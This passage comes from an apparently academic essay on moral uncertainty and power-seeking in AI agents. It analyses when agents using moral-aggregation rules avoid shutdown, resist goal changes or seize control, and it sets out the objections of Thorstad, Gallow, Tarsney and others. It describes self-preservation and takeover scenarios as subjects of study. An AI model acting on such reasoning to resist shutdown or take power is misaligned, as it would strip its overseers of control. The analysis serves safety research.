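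In the second environment, pushing a large man in front of the trolley is worth −1 to the utilitarian theory and −4 to the deontological one. Diverting the trolley toward two people is worth −2 and −1, and doing nothing is worth −X and 0. With X = 6 and equal credences, the unscaled averages are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −3 for doing nothing, so diverting is a natural compromise. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence could always outvote the other and secure its top-ranked option instead.

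Nash voting became somewhat more sensitive to stakes when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single budget, because a theory could save votes for the more important decision. It also produced some compromises when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but didn't test, that a theory might steer the agent into situations with high stakes for its rivals, so that the rivals use up their votes.

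The doomsday action shows how an option that neither theory favors can affect variance voting. The utilitarian theory assigns it −300 and the deontological theory assigns it −10. In a one-step version with X = 5, adding it raises the utilitarian theory's standard deviation from 2 to about 140, but the deontological theory's only from 0.5 to about 4.5. The utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley is then about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the deontological preference for doing nothing.

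A fourth environment resembles the two-step compromise case. The agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. The lie isn't wrong under the utilitarian theory. Under the deontological theory, the lie is mildly wrong and the push is seriously wrong. Lying and then not pushing therefore achieves nothing under the utilitarian theory and is still wrong under the deontological theory.

Agents nevertheless did this in many cases when they learned each theory's values with Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the next action will be the best one according to that theory. The utilitarian theory voted for the lie because its learned values assumed it would also control the next step, but the deontological theory often outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the "illusion of control". It almost disappeared when the agents instead learned from the action they actually took next,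 and it was also rare under Nash voting.

In the compromise case, the illusion can keep an agent running under step-by-step voting. If proportional-chances delegates each expect to control the second vote, they all vote to stay on. Over the six relabelings, the agent is then just as likely to survive as when the delegates vote on whole plans.

Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy, because the policy affects which states the agent visits and so how the theories are scaled. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which an agent keeps switching between two actions. The same thing can happen in the compromise case. Suppose the agent would choose b1 if it stayed on, so staying on is worth 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2:

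| Current policy | Standard deviations of theories 1 and 2 | Votes for staying on | Votes for shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 2 and 3 | 0.51 × 4/2 = 1.02 | 0.49 × 6/3 = 0.98 |
| Stay on | 3.81 and 4.12 | 0.51 × 4/3.81 ≈ 0.54 | 0.49 × 6/4.12 ≈ 0.71 |

The votes favor staying on if the agent's policy is to shut down, and favor shutdown if its policy is to stay on. This calculation assumes the agent never explores. If it instead initially plans to choose b2 after staying on, it settles on shutdown.

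Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once, for 10 million steps. When a run didn't settle, they showed the result they judged most representative, so the exact boundaries between choices are less reliable than the general patterns. They also didn't measure power-seeking. The agents had no off switch and no resources to acquire, and the experiments varied credences and stakes without relabeling the outcomes.

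### Later implementations

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that applies moral theories to complete policies. The system first finds the policies that no other policy beats on every consideration, then compares the possible results of each. It counts an objection to a policy's result under a theory if, by that theory, another policy could have led to a better result and also had better prospects from the start. It picks the policy with the lowest expected number of objections. The system ranks theories by priority, with ties allowed, and doesn't use credences.

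In the test, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. When Hal's interests, Carla's interests and an absolute ban on stealing had equal priority, the planner chose to steal. When it considered only the two people's interests and put Carla's first, it chose a policy with no expected loss to her.

In the compromise case, when both theories have equal priority, every outcome gets two objections. For example, b1 is worse than both alternatives on theory 2. The three outcomes tie in all six relabelings, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

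Kolker and colleagues also describe a version for agents with ordinary goals and costs, which chooses the lowest-cost policy among those that tie. It assumes that any policy with no chance of reaching a goal exceeds the budget. If shutdown doesn't count as reaching a goal, the planner therefore rules out shutdown before considering any moral theory, and the agent keeps running in all six relabelings. If shutdown does count and is the lowest-cost option within the budget, the agent always shuts down. Whether this agent shuts down can therefore depend more on how the goal is defined than on the moral theories.

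Much of the work with language models concerns single judgments, where applying the rule to the whole plan is the same as applying it at each step. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three models, one each on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgments, and combined them using a version of MEC that includes variance normalization. The combination agreed with common-sense judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the best single model. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) has language models rate how moral a person's behavior would seem to the public, both overall and by standards such as justice and utilitarianism.

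Other projects train or instruct language models to follow particular theories. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models utilitarian, deontological or virtue-based reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar situations. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents negotiate an allocation in a clinical scenario over several rounds, and one consults a document based on a chosen ethical framework. The negotiation is closer to a moral parliament, but it covers only one allocation, so it doesn't show whether an agent would give up power now to avoid a later conflict.

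*Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's moral credences to its circumstances while it operates. For instance, the agent might rely less on consequentialist theories when resources are limited, because they do poorly then. Adjusting credences this way would remove the condition that made MEC give the same answer for plans and steps. Suppose an agent in the compromise case has credence 0.65 in theory 1 now but knows that circumstances will lower that credence to 0.45 before the second step. If it commits to a whole plan now, it stays on and chooses b1, worth 6.5. If it decides at each step, it foresees that it would choose b2 if it stayed on. At its present credences b2 is worth only 3.5, so it shuts down.

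## How much does counting relabeled theories tell us about an agent with real moral beliefs?

We can learn very little about what an agent will do from the count alone. Under a neutral rule, the agent keeps running in four of the six relabelings of the compromise case. This gives it a two-thirds chance of continuing to run only if it is equally likely to have any of the six profiles. But an agent gets its moral beliefs from its designers or its training, and some relabelings turn a familiar moral theory into one that nobody holds.

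Thorstad raises this problem for the theorems about power-seeking. He also objects that results about avoiding shutdown don't show that agents would take control from people, and that adding harmless states can reverse the results. These objections are also relevant to moral uncertainty.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking control

Thorstad is responding to the argument that advanced AI agents may permanently disempower humanity. That argument depends on the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The theorems are about agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent that already wants to take over, but it gives no reason to think an agent would want to. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad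 points out that an agent could equally seek power in their sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

The compromise case has the same gap. Its two survival outcomes could be running one hospital and running another, and none of the counts so far involves taking control from anyone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an imaginary superintelligence called Sia would do if her desires were random. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well, and that learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either. But in a sequence of choices, she tends to pick acts that leave her more choices later, as Pac-Man does by avoiding the ghost. Suppose that on each of ten days she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the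 next. If the prizes' values are independent draws from one distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 0.9, which is the chance that the best prize is one of the other nine.

However, an agent may have to risk its life to get more choices. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds and she is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven possible plans, ten of which begin with pulling the trigger, her overall chance of dying is about 53%. Gallow also doubts that a world without people would offer Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

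He does find that random desires often favor keeping those desires, which could give Sia a reason to resist people who want to shut her down and change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Either way, the tendency is a poor guide to an MEC agent that expects to learn, because that agent welcomes changes in its credences if it expects them to track the truth.

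### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection modifies the eight-state environment with the two rooms by replacing the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If it can also stay in each state, Dreamland needs only three states to contain a copy of the right-hand room. The theorem that favored going right over going left then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at least as often as entering either room.

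Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then designers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If adding states to Dreamland makes no difference to the agent, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

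We can build a Dreamland into the compromise case by replacing shutdown with 98 versions of it that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. Each version is worth 6 on both theories. If all relabelings are equally likely, any neutral rule now leads to Dreamland 98% of the time. But there are 9,900 distinct relabelings, and in all but two of them, counting some particular number of sheep has special moral importance. For example, counting exactly 37 sheep might be worth 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2.

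No one believes a theory like that. If we keep only the relabelings in which the number of sheep makes no moral difference, only the original profile and the one that swaps b1 and b2 remain. In both, an MEC agent enters Dreamland and an MFT agent keeps running. If we instead treat Dreamland as one outcome and relabel three outcomes, both agents keep running in four of the six cases, as before.

The count depends on how we divide up the outcomes before relabeling. One reasonable standard is to count two outcomes separately only if the difference between them matters according to some theory the agent gives credence to. This excludes the sheep and many of the outcomes that make survival look much more likely, such as final screens in Montezuma's Revenge that differ only in the score.

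### Should every relabeling count equally?

Thorstad's third objection is that relabeled values are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down, even though an average-reward maximizer would strictly prefer shutdown under only 321 of the 1,680 distinct relabelings of these values, or about 19%. The agent acts on the values it has, so the other relabelings are relevant only if it could easily have had those values instead.

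Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values reversed, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, a crime would come out best in 18 of the 24 relabelings, up from one of two, but he would be no more likely to be a criminal.

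Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They compare their method to a vote among the members of an orbit and note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

How much these differences matter depends on the size of the majority. Suppose there is one shutdown outcome and n survival outcomes, and each relabeling that leads to shutdown is w times as likely as each one that leads to survival. Under a neutral rule, the agent then shuts down with probability

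w/(w + n)

To get even odds between survival and shutdown, designers need to make the shutdown relabelings twice as likely if there are two survival outcomes and 500 times as likely if there are 500. This is probably the best argument for taking the count seriously, since a large majority for survival would take a lot of design effort to overcome.

Thorstad's example suggests that the effort may not grow with the number of outcomes. Someone who has learned not to harm people doesn't need a separate lesson for each crime, so adding crimes to the list raises n and w together. If training instead excluded bad outcomes one at a time, w would stay fixed while n grew, and the count would be a much better guide. The disagreement is therefore largely about how an agent's values generalize, which neither the theorems nor the examples settle.

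Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, treats all relabelings as equally likely because he wants to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals. He applies the same reasoning to power, arguing that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power seems as likely as an attraction to it.

That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about. But if an agent divides its credence among recognizable moral theories, we know quite a lot about it, because many such theories condemn taking control of people by force and few treat it as good in itself. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, and he allows that they might predictably include values that discourage power-seeking.

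He also proves that ignorance isn't always enough to predict which kind of power an agent will seek. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The value of each position depends on the agent's utility function:

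| Utility function | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change either row, so every member of the first orbit favors ruling out and every member of the second favors promoting.

Moral theories can differ in the same way. A morality of prohibitions might forbid one outcome and permit the rest, while only one outcome might be good enough under a theory that requires us to bring about the best result. Suppose an agent has credence p in the first theory and 1 − p in the second, and the forbidden outcome isn't the ideal one. Under MEC, ruling out is worth p + (1 − p)/9 and promoting is worth 11p/12 + (1 − p)/4, so the agent prefers to rule out the forbidden outcome if p is above 5/8. Under MFT, the threshold is 1/2. Relabeling the outcomes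 changes neither threshold.

### Keeping only credible theories

The definition of multiple retargetability can already accommodate some of these objections. It requires the procedure to accept every permuted parameter, so we can limit the accepted parameters to those we find plausible. Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote that their simpler definition sets plausibility aside. For moral uncertainty, we can accept only profiles in which every theory is credible.

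For example, suppose we add a fourth outcome to the compromise case, in which the agent seizes control of a country, and this is worth −20 on both theories. There are now 24 relabelings. We might regard a theory as credible only if it ranks seizing control last, which leaves six. Under either MEC or MFT, the results are:

| Relabelings allowed | Shutdown | b1 or b2 | Seizing control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
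| All 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The 6 with credible theories | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The agent still tends to keep running, because we can swap shutdown's values with those of b1 or b2. It never seizes control, because swapping shutdown's values with those of the seizure produces a theory outside the allowed set. Adding more ways to seize control doesn't change this if they all rank last under both theories. With 97 of them, an agent using a neutral rule would seize control in 97% of the unrestricted relabelings and in none of the credible ones.

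This result depends on the assumption that credible theories rank seizing control last. Utilitarianism doesn't treat control as wrong in itself, so an agent that expected to rule well might value seizing it highly on that theory. Suppose seizing control is worth 20 on theory 1 and still −20 on theory 2. An MFT agent then seizes control, while an MEC agent shuts down because the credence-weighted average for seizing control is only 0.4. If the value on theory 1 rises above about 31, the MEC agent seizes control too.

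Here the agent seeks power because it expects power to be useful on a theory it actually finds credible, and no relabeling is involved. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly argues that systems pursuing problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek power, because power is useful for pursuing objectives. This kind of argument requires a claim about which objectives the agent has, but not a count of relabeled theories.

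Limiting the theories to credible ones can also remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. When we earlier relabeled values that included a two-point penalty for resisting shutdown, an MEC agent kept running only in the four relabelings that moved the penalty to accepting shutdown. If we exclude those four as not credible, two relabelings remain, and in both an MEC agent shuts down while an MFT agent keeps running. All neutral rules give the same average chance of shutdown when we allow every relabeling, but they can give opposite results when we allow only credible theories.

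The rules also respond differently when only some theories include a constraint on resisting. Suppose theory 2, with credence 0.49, subtracts k points for resistance while theory 1 has no objection. We keep the penalty attached to the act and relabel everything else:

| Penalty on theory 2 | Survives under MEC | Survives under MFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k below about 1.8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| k between about 1.8 and 2.2 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
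| k above about 2.2 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The constraint never affects an MFT agent, because theory 1 has slightly more credence. Under MEC, a theory that absolutely forbids resistance might have to assign it infinite disvalue, and then any credence in the theory would determine the choice.

### What training leaves open

A trained AI system may not have the moral theories that philosophers discuss, even if its designers intended it to. Its training might support several sets of values equally well, including some that no human would find credible.

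Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this idea to restrict the set of goals, and the theorem still holds. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and consider every reward function for which its behavior in the training states is optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, an agent may train on levels where the coin is always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit this training equally well. If the coin is then placed somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

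The rewards of states that the agent never visited did not affect its training, so we can permute them and the resulting goal is still compatible with that training. Suppose the agent reaches a new situation and can either shut down, which gives a reward r once, or go to a state with reward s that it can visit repeatedly. Let V be the discounted number of visits, and suppose V is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, r must be at least V × s, so r is greater than s. If we then swap the two rewards, shutting down gives s and visiting the other state gives V × r, which is more. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as shutting down for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit.

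More patient agents have more of these states. If the agent needs d steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramar list as simplifying assumptions that the agent learns a goal at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that the new situation doesn't lead back to any state from training. In their model, the agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once, while it can receive rewards for other states repeatedly. This fits moral theories poorly, because most of them also assign value to what happens to people after the agent shuts down. If the agent received the shutdown reward at every later step, it would collect that reward more often than the reward for any state that took longer to reach, and the swap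 could fail.

The assumption that an agent's goal is chosen at random is also doubtful if the agent has learned general moral principles. Learning that coercion is wrong, for example, constrains its values in situations it has never seen. Thorstad thinks that broad training makes dramatic failures of generalization less likely. He told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The model could therefore recognize the objection, but its behavior while actually running the research would be stronger evidence. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that it isn't very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, although he is sympathetic to the view that systems with problematic objectives would seek power this way by default.

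The goal an agent learns can also differ from the reward its designers choose. Turner and Tadepalli describe Turner's 2022 argument that capable reinforcement learning algorithms don't necessarily produce agents best understood as optimizing their reward. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process, and power-seeking as a property of the agent it produces. A designer who builds credences and a rule such as MEC into the reward can't assume that the trained agent will have those credences or follow that rule.

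A simple model combines these possibilities. Suppose that with probability q, the agent learns the intended theories and accepts shutdown. Otherwise, its profile is a random relabeling, with one shutdown outcome and n survival outcomes. Under a neutral rule, it avoids shutdown with probability

(1 − q) × n/(n + 1)

If q is 0.9, this is about 7% with two survival outcomes and about 10% with 500. If q is 0.5, the figures are about 33% and 50%. The result depends much more on q than on the number of outcomes, and we can't learn q by counting relabelings. Even so, q would have to be very high for us to ignore the remaining risk. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.
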